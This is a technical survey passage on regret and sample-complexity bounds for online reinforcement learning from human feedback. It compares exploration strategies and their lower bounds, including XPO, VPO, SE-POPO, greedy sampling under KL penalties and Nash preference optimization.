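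In every round, RPO must also run a reinforcement learning algorithm that comes within 1/√T of the best policy for any reward it receives. Methods with such a guarantee exist for small or linear problems. For larger ones, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues suggest proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for training language models and robots. They used 30 PPO steps per round to balance a simulated pole on a cart, a task where it is at least plausible that PPO gets as close to the best policy as the theorem requires. For a language model, each round would require a substantial training run, and someone would first have to supply features in which people's preferences are linear.

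## Lower bounds and the algorithms built to escape them

The bound for XPO contains a factor of e^(2R_max), and the bound for VPO contains one that also grows exponentially in 1/β. Lower bounds help determine whether such a factor reflects a real weakness of the algorithm or a loose proof. Each consists of a small problem that satisfies the usual assumptions, including Bradley-Terry preferences and realizability, and a proof that a given algorithm does badly on it for a long time. The examples for online RLHF need only two or three options and no prompts. In all of them, the learner keeps requesting duels with uninformative results.

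### Online DPO and the option it never tries

Online DPO samples both responses from the current policy and has no exploration bonus. Xie and colleagues test it on two options, A with reward 1 and B with reward ½. The reference policy picks A with probability e^(−1/(8β)), which is about 4 in a million at β = 0.01. The learner's policy class contains only the reference policy and the optimal one.

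In nearly every round, both samples are B. Comparing B with itself yields no information, and the DPO loss is log 2 under either policy. The proof breaks this tie in favor of the reference policy, so the next round starts the same way. With probability about 37%, A never appears in the first ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds, and in that case J stays at least 1/8 below the optimum throughout. At β = 0.01, this lasts about 134,000 rounds, and the exact shortfall is 0.375. The same argument applies to offline DPO if the comparisons come from the reference policy.

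The duration depends heavily on β. It is only 259 rounds at β = 0.02 and 6 at β = 0.05. The best values for InstructGPT were around 0.01 to 0.02, so the theorem raises a serious concern at 0.01 and a mild one at 0.02. A smaller β makes the problem worse because it allows a poorer reference policy while the optimal policy still picks A almost every time.

Sampling from the current model is therefore not enough if that model never produces the better answer. XPO's bonus solves this particular problem after a single duel. The log-probability of B is about 0 under the reference policy and −37.5 under the optimal one, so the bonus breaks the tie in favour of the optimal policy.

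The rewards in this example differ by only ½, so the failure and the factor e^(R_max) have different causes.

### What a lopsided duel costs

Suppose a learner must find the better of two options, whose true rewards are 9 and 8. It could test each against an opponent with reward 0. The better option would win 99.99% of its duels, losing about one in 8,100, and the other would win 99.97%, losing about one in 3,000. To pick the better option 95% of the time by counting losses, the learner has to test each one about 28,000 times. By then, the better option has typically lost three or four duels and the other about nine.

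The learner could also compare the two options directly. The better one then wins 73% of the time, so the majority winner of 11 duels is the better option with 95% probability. Comparing each with the weak opponent instead takes about 55,000 duels.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factor to the small slope of σ at large reward differences. As in XPO's proof, errors in win probabilities have to be converted into errors in rewards by dividing by this slope, which multiplies them by about 8,100 for a duel with a reward difference of 9 and by about e^(R_max) for a difference of R_max.

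Wide reward ranges occur in ordinary problems. If a question has a single correct answer, nearly everyone prefers that answer to a wrong one, and under the Bradley-Terry model this requires a large reward difference. But the calculation above suggests that much of the exponential factor depends on the choice of opponent, which the learner controls.

### Two examples against optimistic algorithms

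Li and Yan used this intuition to derive lower bounds for algorithms that do have an exploration bonus. Both of their examples have three options, A, B and C. The number m measures how rarely the reference policy picks a good option, and R_max is the reward range the learner allows for.

| | Example against VPO | Example against XPO's sampling rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who duels | Two responses from the current policy | One from the current policy, one from the reference policy |
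| Rewards of A, B and C | 1, 0, 0 | R_max, R_max − 2, 0 |
| Reference policy | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/m, 1/m, 1 − 2/m |
| Shortfall in J per round | At least 1/2 | At least 0.01 |
| Duration in rounds | ½·e^(R_max/β) | The smaller of m and ½·e^(R_max) |
| Probability of this failure | At least 0.16 | At least 1/64 |

In the example against VPO, the calibration policy picks A, the best option, more than half the time. VPO's bonus favours reward functions under which training could improve a lot on the calibration policy. With probability 4/9, the first duel does not include A, so the data don't show how A compares with the others. The most optimistic reward function then gives A a reward of 0 and at least one other option a reward of R_max. The next policy picks A with probability at most 1/(2 + e^(R_max/β)).

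The bonus correctly reflects the uncertainty in the gap between A and the other two options. But both responses come from a policy that almost never picks A, so the learner almost always compares B with C, and the gap to A stays as uncertain as before. With R_max = 1, this lasts for about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and about 10^43 rounds at β = 0.01. The exponential dependence on 1/β in VPO's bound therefore comes from the algorithm itself, not just from the proof.

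Using the uniform reference policy for calibration would not help. If B beats C in the first duel, the objective is then highest for the reward function that gives B the reward R_max and gives A and C nothing. After that, VPO almost always compares B with itself. Xie and colleagues had already warned that sampling both responses from the current policy can fail when β is small, even with a good reference policy, which is why XPO takes one of them from the reference policy. (In their own experiments, however, they sampled both from the current policy.)

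The other example shows the drawback of XPO's rule. With R_max = 10, options A, B and C have rewards 10, 8 and 0, and the reference policy nearly always picks C. Both A and B beat C in almost every duel. As long as the learner has seen only wins over C, the data and the bonus both favour giving A and B the maximum reward, so the learner picks each about half the time. A would beat B in 88% of direct duels, but the learner hardly ever requests one. The theorem guarantees a shortfall of at least 0.01, while a direct calculation for β = 0.1 gives about 0.93.

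How long the failure lasts depends on the reference policy as well as on R_max. For R_max = 10, the limit of ½·e^(R_max) is about 11,000 rounds, but the failure lasts that long only if the reference policy picks A and B less than once in 11,000 times each. If it picks each 1% of the time, the theorem covers only 100 rounds. XPO's upper bound is far larger, at a number of duels proportional to e^(4R_max), or about 10^17 for R_max = 10. Some exponential dependence on R_max is unavoidable with a fixed weak opponent, but it may be much weaker than XPO's bound suggests.

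The example matches the main version of XPO exactly, but it does not cover a more general version in which the opponent can come from a mixture of all past policies. Li and Yan say that SELM follows the same rule as XPO, but this is only loosely true, given how SELM builds its pairs and updates its reference policy.

### SE-POPO: a better opponent in every interval

Chen and colleagues' SE-POPO algorithm modifies this family of methods by replacing the opponent at intervals and giving a bonus for a high predicted win probability instead of a high predicted reward.

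Within an interval, the opponent's responses y′ come from a fixed policy, at first the reference policy. The learner runs a subroutine called POPO, which minimizes the DPO loss minus the bonus

α · E[ σ( r_π(x, y) − r_π(x, y′) ) ],

where y comes from the candidate policy π, and r_π is the reward that π implies, as in XPO. The expectation is the win rate against the opponent that π predicts for itself. This bonus levels off. Against an opponent with reward 0, a reward of 9 earns hardly more than a reward of 8, so the learner gains almost nothing from optimism about differences it cannot measure.

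POPO's guarantee uses a matching kind of regret, the sum over rounds of

P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′),

where y* is the best response. This preference regret is at most of order √(dT), up to logarithms and the size of the reward class, plus β·T times the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference policy. R_max does not appear, because the proof never converts probabilities into rewards.

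But low preference regret against a weak opponent does not mean much. A policy with reward 8 has a preference regret of only 0.0002 per round against an opponent with reward 0, when the best option has reward 9. To get a guarantee about rewards, Chen and colleagues prove a preference-to-reward lemma. If r(y) − r(y′) ≤ 1, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [ P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ].

With an opponent of reward 7.5 and R_max = 10, the options with rewards 9 and 8 have win probabilities of 0.82 and 0.62. The right-hand side of the inequality is then 39, above the true gap of 1. With an opponent of reward 0, the right-hand side would be 0.04, so the inequality would be false. The condition excludes that case by requiring an opponent that is not much worse than y. Under this condition, preference regret bounds reward regret up to a factor proportional to R_max instead of e^(R_max).

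The learner finds such an opponent in stages. Even when the opponent is poor, POPO returns a policy that beats it nearly as often as the best policy would. This policy must be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount, and it becomes the opponent for the next interval. Suppose the best reward is 9, the first opponent has reward 0, and the policy POPO returns always has a win rate 0.1 below the best possible. If each policy plays a single option, the successive opponents have rewards of about 2.2, 4.4, 6.5 and 8.0. The theorem uses R_max intervals, rounded up, so ten are enough for R_max = 10.

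Altogether, SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of duels of order

d · R_max^7 · log(|R|/δ) / ε²,

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed probability of failure. For d = 10, a million candidates and ε = 0.1, this is about 14,000 duels if R_max is 1 and 140 billion if R_max is 10, without constants and most logarithms. XPO's theorem requires about 3 million and more than 10^24 duels for comparable problems. So the improvement is enormous, but 140 billion comparisons are still far more than anyone could collect from people.

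Chen and colleagues assume that the win probability itself is linear in d known features of a pair of responses. This assumption can always be met for a finite set of K options by using one feature per pair, which makes d about K². It usually fails for rewards that are linear in a few features, because σ is curved. An appendix extends the result to other classes by replacing d with a general complexity measure, but such measures can also grow with the reward range. The absence of e^(R_max) from the formula is therefore a real gain only for classes where d stays small.

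Computing the bonus exactly requires sampling new responses from the candidate policy during training, which the researchers found too slow. Their practical version leaves out the candidate's response and keeps only the average of σ(−r_π(x, y′)) over the opponent's responses. They prove that this changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence. The simplified bonus closely resembles XPO's because it also lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, but σ limits how much the learner can gain by doing so.

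### Li and Yan's repair: the previous policy as opponent

Li and Yan update the opponent in every round. Their algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw one option from the previous policy and one from the current policy, and request a duel between them.
2. Find the reward function that best combines a high likelihood of the answers so far with a large possible improvement on the current policy.
3. Make the optimal policy for that reward function the next policy.

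The current policy plays the role of VPO's calibration policy. The next policy puts more weight on options whose advantage over the current policy is uncertain, and the next duel compares draws from these two policies.

This fixes both examples. In the example against VPO, the baseline becomes a policy that plays only B and C, so optimism now favours the untried option A, which is soon compared with B or C. In the example against XPO's rule, a learner undecided between A and B compares them directly in about half of its duels, and a few dozen duels are enough to decide between them.

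For K options and β = 0, where only reward counts, regret is at most of order

(K^(3/2) · R_max^(3/2) + K² · R_max) · √T,

up to logarithms. For a positive β, the result depends on how well the reference policy agrees with people. Whenever people prefer one option to another by odds of at least τ, the reference policy must give the preferred option at least 1/m times the probability of the other. (This m plays the same role as in the example above.) KL-regularized regret is then at most

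(τ + m^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) · poly(K, R_max, log T),

where the last factor is a polynomial whose degree does not depend on β.

A rough calculation shows that e^(R_max) disappears because the learner rarely plays the very lopsided pairs that are hard to learn about. If two options have rewards that differ by g, estimating that gap accurately takes on the order of e^g duels. But a policy that is nearly optimal for the KL-regularized objective picks the worse option at most about m·e^(−g/β) times as often as the better one, so over T rounds the learner requests at most about T·m·e^(−g/β) duels between them. The loss from a poor estimate is limited by the smaller of these two numbers, which is at most (mT)^(β/(β+1)), however large g is. For β = 0.1, m = 100 and a million rounds, that is about 5.

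A poor reference policy also does much less damage. When m = 11,000 and β = 0.1, XPO's rule can fail for 11,000 rounds, while m^β is only about 2.5.

The exponent of T is ½ at β = 0 and rises towards 1 as β grows. It is 0.502 at β = 0.01, 0.524 at β = 0.1, and two thirds at β = 1. Over a million rounds, these rates are 1.04, 1.4 and 10 times √T. At the values of β that developers choose, an exponential factor can therefore be removed with a negligible increase in the rate.

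It is not known whether avoiding exponential factors requires a slower rate. Li and Yan conjecture that it does, and that the rate must depend on β, because a strong pull towards the reference policy slows learning. They gave no proof, and in September 2025 they listed the best possible rate as an open question. SE-POPO's rate of 1/ε² does not contradict the conjecture, because its theorem requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, and Li and Yan's exponent also approaches ½ as β goes to zero.

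### Two claims to be first

Chen and colleagues describe SE-POPO as the first online RLHF algorithm whose sample complexity is polynomial in the reward range. Later that year, Li and Yan wrote that their algorithm was, to their knowledge, the first whose regret is polynomial in all the parameters of the model. Both claims can be true because one is about sample complexity and the other is about regret.

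SE-POPO's theorem covers only the final policy, measured by reward without a KL penalty. The policies it plays along the way can be poor, especially in the early intervals. If the learner ran SE-POPO and then committed to the result, its regret would grow like T^(2/3). The theorem also requires a very small β, well below 0.001 for a million rounds, so it has little bearing on training with a KL penalty of the usual strength. It does allow prompts and large sets of responses, as long as d is small.

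Li and Yan bound the total regret over all rounds for a fixed β. However, their theorem covers only a finite set of K options without prompts and treats each option separately. The bound's factor of K² makes it useless for the set of all responses a language model can write.

Older results on dueling bandits already avoid the exponential factor when there is no KL penalty and the set of options is finite. Versatile-DB, the 2022 algorithm in which two bandit learners play each other, has regret of at most 4√(KT) + 1, measured in win probabilities. For Bradley-Terry preferences with R_max = 10, average regret is at most about 20 times that, or roughly 80√(KT). Versatile-DB avoids the exponential factor for much the same reason as the newer algorithms, which is that each learner's opponent improves along with it. SE-POPO extends such guarantees to large classes of responses, and Li and Yan add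 the KL penalty, but no bound yet combines the two.

### A bonus based on past comparisons

The bonuses in XPO, VPO and SE-POPO do not track which kinds of responses the learner has already compared. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this makes them unreliable with limited data. After a few unfavourable comparisons, the policy may stop producing a whole class of responses, including some very good ones.

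DEPO, an algorithm published in May 2026, reuses the width √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ) from linear dueling bandits, where ψ is now the feature vector of a pair of responses. DEPO adds a multiple of this width to the predicted reward difference inside SE-POPO's bonus, so unfamiliar pairs get a larger bonus than familiar ones. For a language model, DEPO computes the features by averaging the frozen reference model's internal activations over the tokens of each response and compressing the result to 512 numbers.

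Zhang and colleagues assume a reward that is linear in d features and prove that preference regret is at most of order

√T · log(|R|/δ) + e^(O(S)) · d · √T,

where S limits the reward differences. The exponential factor is back, because the width of the confidence interval again depends on the flattest part of σ. So in this respect the guarantee is weaker than POPO's, although it rests on a more natural assumption about features.

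The paper gives another bound for problems where the comparisons cover all directions well. If the average of ψψᵀ is at least γ in every direction, √(dT/γ) replaces d√T. Apart from constants and logarithms, the new bound can at best match the old one, although Zhang and colleagues present it as an improvement on the worst case. They assume that ψ has length at most 1, which forces γ to be at most 1/d, so √(dT/γ) is never smaller than d√T.

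The tested version of DEPO departs from the theory in two ways. It rescales the widths so that a typical bonus stays about the same size as data accumulates, whereas in the theorem the bonus shrinks. Its published formula also raises the probability of the opponent's responses, whereas SE-POPO's lowers it, though this may be a misprint. DEPO collected somewhat more varied comparisons than other methods did. A measure of how evenly the comparisons covered the 512 directions was 0.81 for DEPO, 0.77 for POPO, 0.75 for XPO and 0.73 for DPO.

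Zhang and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent when training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. After three rounds, the win rate was 92.5% when both responses came from the current model and 91.7% when one came from the reference model. The average reward-model scores differed far more, at 0.21 and −2.63. Chen and colleagues had found a similar pattern with DPO, where win rates against the starting model were 91.2% and 89.4%. A fixed weak opponent thus seems to hold back real language models too, and win rates against a weak model show little of the difference.

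## Proofs that rely on the KL penalty, with or without a hidden reward

So far, the online RLHF algorithms with guarantees explore deliberately, through a bonus or through the choice of opponent. When regret includes the KL penalty, a learner can achieve logarithmic regret without either. It fits a reward to its past duels and plays the best policy for that reward, without accounting for uncertainty. This works because the penalty forces every candidate policy to stay random. A similar argument works when there is no hidden reward and training becomes a game between two policies. In both cases, the regret bound includes a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β, which much of the later work tries to avoid.

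### Why the reference policy covers everything

Suppose rewards lie in [0, 1], and write η for 1/β. The optimal policy for a candidate reward f is

π_f(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(ηf(x, y)) / Z(x).

The exponential lies between 1 and e^η. Z(x) is the average of the same exponential over reference responses, so it lies in the same range. The ratio π_f(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) is therefore between e^(−η) and e^η.

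At β = 1, no candidate policy writes a response more than 2.7 times as often as the reference policy does, or less than 0.37 times as often. A learner that samples from the reference policy therefore sees every response that matters reasonably often. Ordinary bandits lack this property because their best policy always plays one option, which the learner may have given up on. The gambler described earlier never returns to the better slot machine after one unlucky try. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, a gambler who estimates that machine's payout at 0 and the other's at 1 still plays the better machine 27% of the time, and so soon discovers the mistake.

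The penalty also limits the regret caused by small errors in the estimated reward. KL-regularized regret is proportional to a KL divergence, so it grows with the square of the error. For example, with two options whose rewards are 1 and 0.5, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, a learner that overestimates the gap by 0.1 has a regret of 0.00115 per round. Overestimating it by 0.05 gives a regret of 0.00029, a quarter as much. Estimation errors shrink like 1/√t after t duels, so the regret in round t shrinks like 1/t and adds up to about log T over T rounds. Without a penalty, the regret in each round can be as large as the error itself, so the total can be of order √T.

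### The greedy algorithm and its bound

The algorithm of Wu and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Ask which response is better.
3. Fit a reward function to all the duels so far by maximum likelihood, choosing from a class of N candidates.
4. Make the optimal policy for that reward function the next policy.

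This is XPO with the bonus removed. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the class contains the true reward, KL-regularized regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

e^η · d · log(NT/δ).

Here d is a version of the eluder dimension that adds up the learner's squared uncertainty over the T rounds, counting at most 1 per round. For linear rewards, d itself grows like log T, so the regret is of order (log T)².

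The factor e^η arises because the regret and the data involve responses from different policies. The regret depends on errors about the responses of a policy somewhere between the learner's and the optimal one, while the data come from the policies the learner played. The ratio bound converts one average into the other, which introduces the exponential factor. The full proof gives 4η·e^(2η+1), a larger factor than the one in the theorem's statement.

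Earlier in 2025, Zhao and co-authors published an optimistic algorithm that also has logarithmic regret, but without the exponential factor. It must compute an uncertainty bonus in every round, which greedy sampling avoids.

When the penalty is strong, the learner hardly needs to work online. Wu's group prove that a fixed dataset in which both responses come from the reference policy is enough to come within ε of the optimal policy, if it contains at least

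6η · e^(2η+1) · log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons. At β = 1, with a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is about 20,000. The formula does not contain the eluder dimension, because the learner does not have to worry about surprises on responses that its data have missed. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* carries this advantage over to the online problem. It proves polylogarithmic regret for greedy sampling under strong KL regularization, with no explicit dependence on the eluder dimension. As the penalty weakens, the policy becomes more concentrated and explores less on its own, and algorithms with added exploration then have the better bounds.

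However, a strong penalty also leaves little to learn. For rewards in [0, 1], Hoeffding's lemma implies that training can raise the objective J above the reference policy's value by at most η/8. At β = 1 that is 0.125, so a learner that never trains has regret of at most 0.125 per round. With d = 10 and a million candidates, the bound for greedy sampling is smaller than this after roughly 190,000 duels. At β = 0.1 it takes tens of trillions of duels.

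### How the bound fits with online DPO's failure

At β = 0.01, e^η is about 10^43, so the logarithmic bound is uninformative at any realistic sample size. It therefore doesn't contradict the lower bound for online DPO, in which a learner wastes about 134,000 rounds because the reference policy almost never generates the better of two responses.

That example also satisfies the assumptions of the greedy theorem if the learner has to choose between the true reward function and a constant one, for which the reference policy is optimal. If the learner breaks ties in favour of the constant reward, greedy sampling gets stuck in the same way as online DPO. With a probability of about 37%, it accumulates a regret of about 50,000 before it first sees the better response. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor e^η is necessary. The example shows that the regret bound for greedy sampling needs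 a factor of at least about e^(η/8), though their proof gives one closer to e^(2η).

Even the best algorithm may need many rounds to reach the logarithmic rate. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies K options whose numerical rewards the learner observes directly. If η is at least √(T/K), every algorithm has regret of order √(KT) on some problem, up to a factor of log K, which is the usual rate without a penalty. At β = 0.01, the condition holds until T reaches 10,000K, or 10 million rounds for a thousand options. Under stronger regularization, regret must still grow with log T. The paper's algorithm, KL-UCB, matches the lower bounds in both cases up to logarithmic factors.

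Low KL-regularized regret also does not imply high reward. The optimal policy under the penalty still gives worse responses some probability, and its average reward can be as much as β·log(1/p) below the best response's, where p is the probability that the reference policy gives the best response. If p is 1%, a guarantee that this shortfall stays below 0.01 requires a β of about 0.002, at which e^η is 10^200. A developer who cares about plain reward therefore cannot just lower β and rely on the greedy theorem.

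### Bounded regret for the best response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that a greedy learner's total regret can stay below a fixed constant however long it runs, but under a different definition of regret. Temperature-zero regret is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. It excludes the random responses that the learner samples to collect feedback.

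Picking the best response is easier than matching the optimal policy under the KL penalty, which requires estimating how much better each response is than the others, and those estimates improve slowly. The learner can pick the best response once its errors are smaller than half the gap between that response and the runner-up. The probability of a larger error shrinks exponentially with the number of duels, so the total expected regret is finite. With a fixed dataset sampled from the reference policy, the same argument shows that on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons, instead of 1/ε, are enough to bring the expected regret below ε.

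The theorem requires exact maximum likelihood and a realizable class of reward functions. The class must also be compact, which roughly means that a finite number of functions can approximate all of it. Finally, under every function in the class, not only the true one, the best response's reward must exceed the second-best's by at least a fixed margin.

The margin condition is much more restrictive than it looks. Two reward functions that differ by less than half the margin everywhere must have the same best response. So if small changes can turn any function in the class into any other, as when a neural network's weights are gradually adjusted, then all the functions have the same best response to almost every prompt, and there is nothing left to learn. The theorem is informative only if the class splits into separate groups with different best responses. Kang acknowledges that the class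 in the paper's simulation violates the condition, because it includes a reward function under which all responses tie. In that simulation, with six options and β between 1/3 and 1, temperature-zero regret still fell almost to zero within 100 rounds.

The constant is also very large. For pairwise comparisons of rewards that lie between −B and B after centring, it is proportional to e^(8ηB). With B = 1, the bound allows for at least a few million rounds of errors at β = 1, and more than 10^350 at β = 0.01. The version for a fixed dataset has no such factor, but it depends on how clearly the reference policy's own responses distinguish right candidates from wrong ones. They hardly do so if the best response is rare.

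### Other penalties

Some developers replace the KL divergence with another measure of distance from the reference policy. An f-divergence averages f(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over reference responses, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The KL penalty corresponds to f(u) = u log u. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves logarithmic regret for a broad family of f-divergence penalties, again for Bradley-Terry preferences and rewards in [0, 1].

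Their theorem covers an optimistic algorithm, which adds an uncertainty bonus to the fitted reward and compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They test greedy sampling only in simulations, where it does well. The bound is of order η · C · d · log(NT/δ), where C depends on f. It is linear in η, so at β = 0.01 the bonus reduces a factor of 10^43 to 100.

C measures how much an error in the reward can change the optimal policy. The relative change in a response's probability is proportional to 1/(u·f″(u)), where u is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, and C is the largest value of this expression. For the KL penalty, the expression is always 1. For a mixture of the KL and chi-squared penalties, with f(u) = u log u + (u − 1)², it is 1/(1 + 2u), which is below 1, so errors change the policy less. For the forward KL penalty,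 with f(u) = −log u, it is u, which is large wherever the optimal policy gives a response much more probability than the reference policy does.

The paper also gives an algorithm without a bonus. It samples mainly the responses whose optimal probability is most sensitive to reward errors, because those errors affect regret the most. With enough duels, its final policy has a shortfall of order 1/T. The proofs exclude the pure chi-squared penalty and total variation, for which the optimal policy can give some responses zero probability.

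### A game between two policies

A group of people can have cyclic preferences even if each person is perfectly consistent. If one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. No hidden reward can describe this. (How often real preferences form cycles is a separate, empirical question.)

Nash learning from human feedback handles such cases by treating training as a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each tries to win the comparison without moving far from the reference policy. The first policy maximizes, and the second minimizes,

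J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ beats π₂) − β · KL(π₁, π_ref) + β · KL(π₂, π_ref).

At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing on its own. The game is symmetric, so both policies are the same at the equilibrium and J equals ½. The equilibrium policy satisfies

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(η · P(y beats π* | x)),

which is the familiar formula with a win rate in place of the reward.

The earlier table with a cycle shows how the penalty changes the solution. There, A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.95, and C beats A with probability 0.6. With a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium plays the options as follows:

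| β | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| No penalty | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A strong penalty favours B, which has the best win rate against the uniform reference policy. As β shrinks, the equilibrium approaches the von Neumann winner.

The regret of a policy π in one round is ½ minus the lowest J(π, π₂) that any opponent π₂ can achieve. Regret is therefore measured against an opponent chosen with exact knowledge of π, though that opponent is also subject to its own KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the uniform policy in this example has a regret of 0.041 per round, mostly because the opponent can play B more often.

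### Greedy sampling in the game

Greedy sampling also works here with small changes. The learner fits a preference function to its past duels, computes the equilibrium of the game under that function, and samples one response from it. The other response again comes from the reference policy. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, every candidate equilibrium gives each response a probability within a factor of e^η of its probability under the reference policy, as before.

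Wu and colleagues prove regret of order e^η · d · log(NT/δ) for this algorithm, where N and d now describe a class of preference functions. This was the first logarithmic bound for general preferences. The previous result, by Ye and co-authors in 2024, implied √T regret and required choosing the opponent optimistically.

An error in the fitted preferences does harm twice in a game. It distorts the win rates that the learner uses to choose its policy, and it also makes the learner expect the wrong opponent. The learner's own policy is the best response to itself under the fitted preferences, while the true best response may put its weight elsewhere. The proof bounds the difference between these two opponents by the error in the fitted preferences, but this takes several more conversions between policies, each with its own exponential factor. The factor in the full proof ends up as 4η·e^(3η)·(4η²·e^(6η)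 + 1), which grows like e^(9η):

| β | e^η, as in both theorems | Factor in the Bradley-Terry proof | Factor in the general-preference proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 80 | 130,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 5 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^43 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10^43 | 8 × 10^89 | 10^398 |

The paper's simulations use six options and set β to 1, ½ and ⅓. At β = 1, greedy sampling had slightly more regret than optimistic methods. The simulations do not test the weak penalties for which the theory gives reason for concern.

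### Generalized bilinear preferences

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, remove the exponential factor by assuming more about the form of the preferences. Each response has a known vector φ of d features, and

P(a beats b) = σ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)),

where Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. This condition ensures that the probabilities of a beating b and of b beating a add up to one.

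The model includes linear rewards as a special case. If each option a has feature vector (r(a), 1) and Θ has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the expression inside σ is r(a) − r(b), which gives the Bradley-Terry model. The same matrix can also produce a cycle. If the feature vectors of three options are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1 and Θ is multiplied by 0.47, each option beats the next one around the circle about 60% of the time.

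The proof does not use the formula for the optimal policy. It starts from the fact that a policy playing against itself wins exactly half the time, whatever Θ is. The learner's estimate is therefore always correct for that match, and its error matters only to the extent that the best-responding opponent differs from the learner's own policy. Call the regret in a round X, and let E measure the error in Θ along the features of the responses that the learner writes. The penalty discourages the opponent from deviating unless it gains enough by doing so, which limits the distance between the two policies to about √(ηX). Leaving out constants, this gives

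X ≤ √(ηX) · E + E²,

and solving for X gives a regret of order (η + 1)E². Errors again enter as a square, but the factor is now linear in η. The argument needs only a strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a minimum amount everywhere, so it covers many alternatives to the KL divergence.

The learner still has to make E small. Lee and colleagues assume access to an exploration policy whose responses cover all d feature directions, with an average squared component of at least C_min in each. The learner plays its greedy policy against responses from this exploration policy. In the notation used for linear dueling bandits, regret is then at most of the order of the smaller of

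η · κ · d⁴ · (log T)² / C_min and √(κ/C_min) · d² · √T · log T.

With d = 10, β = 0.01 and the most favourable values of C_min (0.1) and κ (4), the first bound falls below 1 per round after about 18 billion duels and the second after about 100 million. These figures leave out constants, but someone could imagine running that many duels, unlike 10^398. The second bound does not depend on β, so it still holds as the penalty disappears.

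The exploration policy plays the role that the ratio to the reference policy played before. In the example where online DPO fails, the exploration policy would have to generate the better response regularly, so someone would have to supply a source of such responses. Lee and colleagues suggest querying several language models or sampling at different temperatures (a setting that controls randomness). They also show how to find an approximate exploration policy using resources that do not grow with T, provided the prompts are varied enough. C_min is at most 1/d, and it can be far smaller if the features are nearly redundant.

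The factor d⁴ is a serious problem for large d, so the paper also gives an algorithm for when Θ has low rank, at most 2q. The learner explores for a fixed number of rounds, T₀, then fits a low-rank matrix and commits to the resulting equilibrium. Its regret is of order √(ηqT)/C_min², leaving out κ and logarithms, whereas explore-then-commit strategies usually have regret of order T^(2/3). Here, exploration leaves a squared error of order 1/T₀, so the total regret is roughly T₀ + ηqT/T₀, which is smallest when T₀ is about √(ηqT).

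### ENPO and adversarial opponents

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that exploration is as necessary in the game as it is for online DPO. They study iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), a practical method that never fits a preference function. In each round, INPO uses a mirror descent update to shift the current policy towards responses that tend to beat it, with penalties for moving far from the current policy and from the reference policy.

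A policy that keeps changing can still fail to try everything. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret stays above a constant in every round until the learner has used about δ·e^(1/(4β))/4 samples. The severity depends heavily on β, as in the example for online DPO. For δ = 0.1, the threshold is 1.8 billion samples at β = 0.01 but only 6,700 at β = 0.02.

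A game also makes exploration harder. A learner that maximizes reward needs to find good responses. In a game, the regret depends on an opponent that may write responses the learner has never seen, so the learner also has to find out what could beat it. Exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO) repeats three steps for this purpose:

1. Collect pairs in which one response comes from an earlier policy and the other from a separate explorer policy. Estimate how often each response in the data so far beats the current policy, using fresh comparisons.
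2. Fit the next policy to the mirror-descent update implied by these win rates. Add a term that raises the probability of the learner's own recent responses, so that the policy does not change too abruptly.
3. Choose a new explorer. It should write responses on which the new policy and some alternative policy disagree strongly, even though the two agree on past pairs.

The term in the second step pushes the policy toward familiar responses, whereas XPO's bonus pushes it away from them. ENPO uses the explorer to find unfamiliar responses instead.

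The resulting bound grows as √T in the number of rounds T. It is polynomial rather than exponential in 1/β, as long as the limit V on the policies' implied rewards is moderate. It also includes a measure of how often past data can leave a policy's next error undetected, similar to the one in XPO's analysis.

But the result looks better measured in rounds than in comparisons. In round t, ENPO uses about t³ comparisons, because it re-estimates the win rates of about t² responses with t comparisons each. The first thousand rounds therefore use about 250 billion comparisons in total. Halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds, and so 256 times as many comparisons. Nan and colleagues say that they did not try to optimize the batch size and that better sampling could reduce it.

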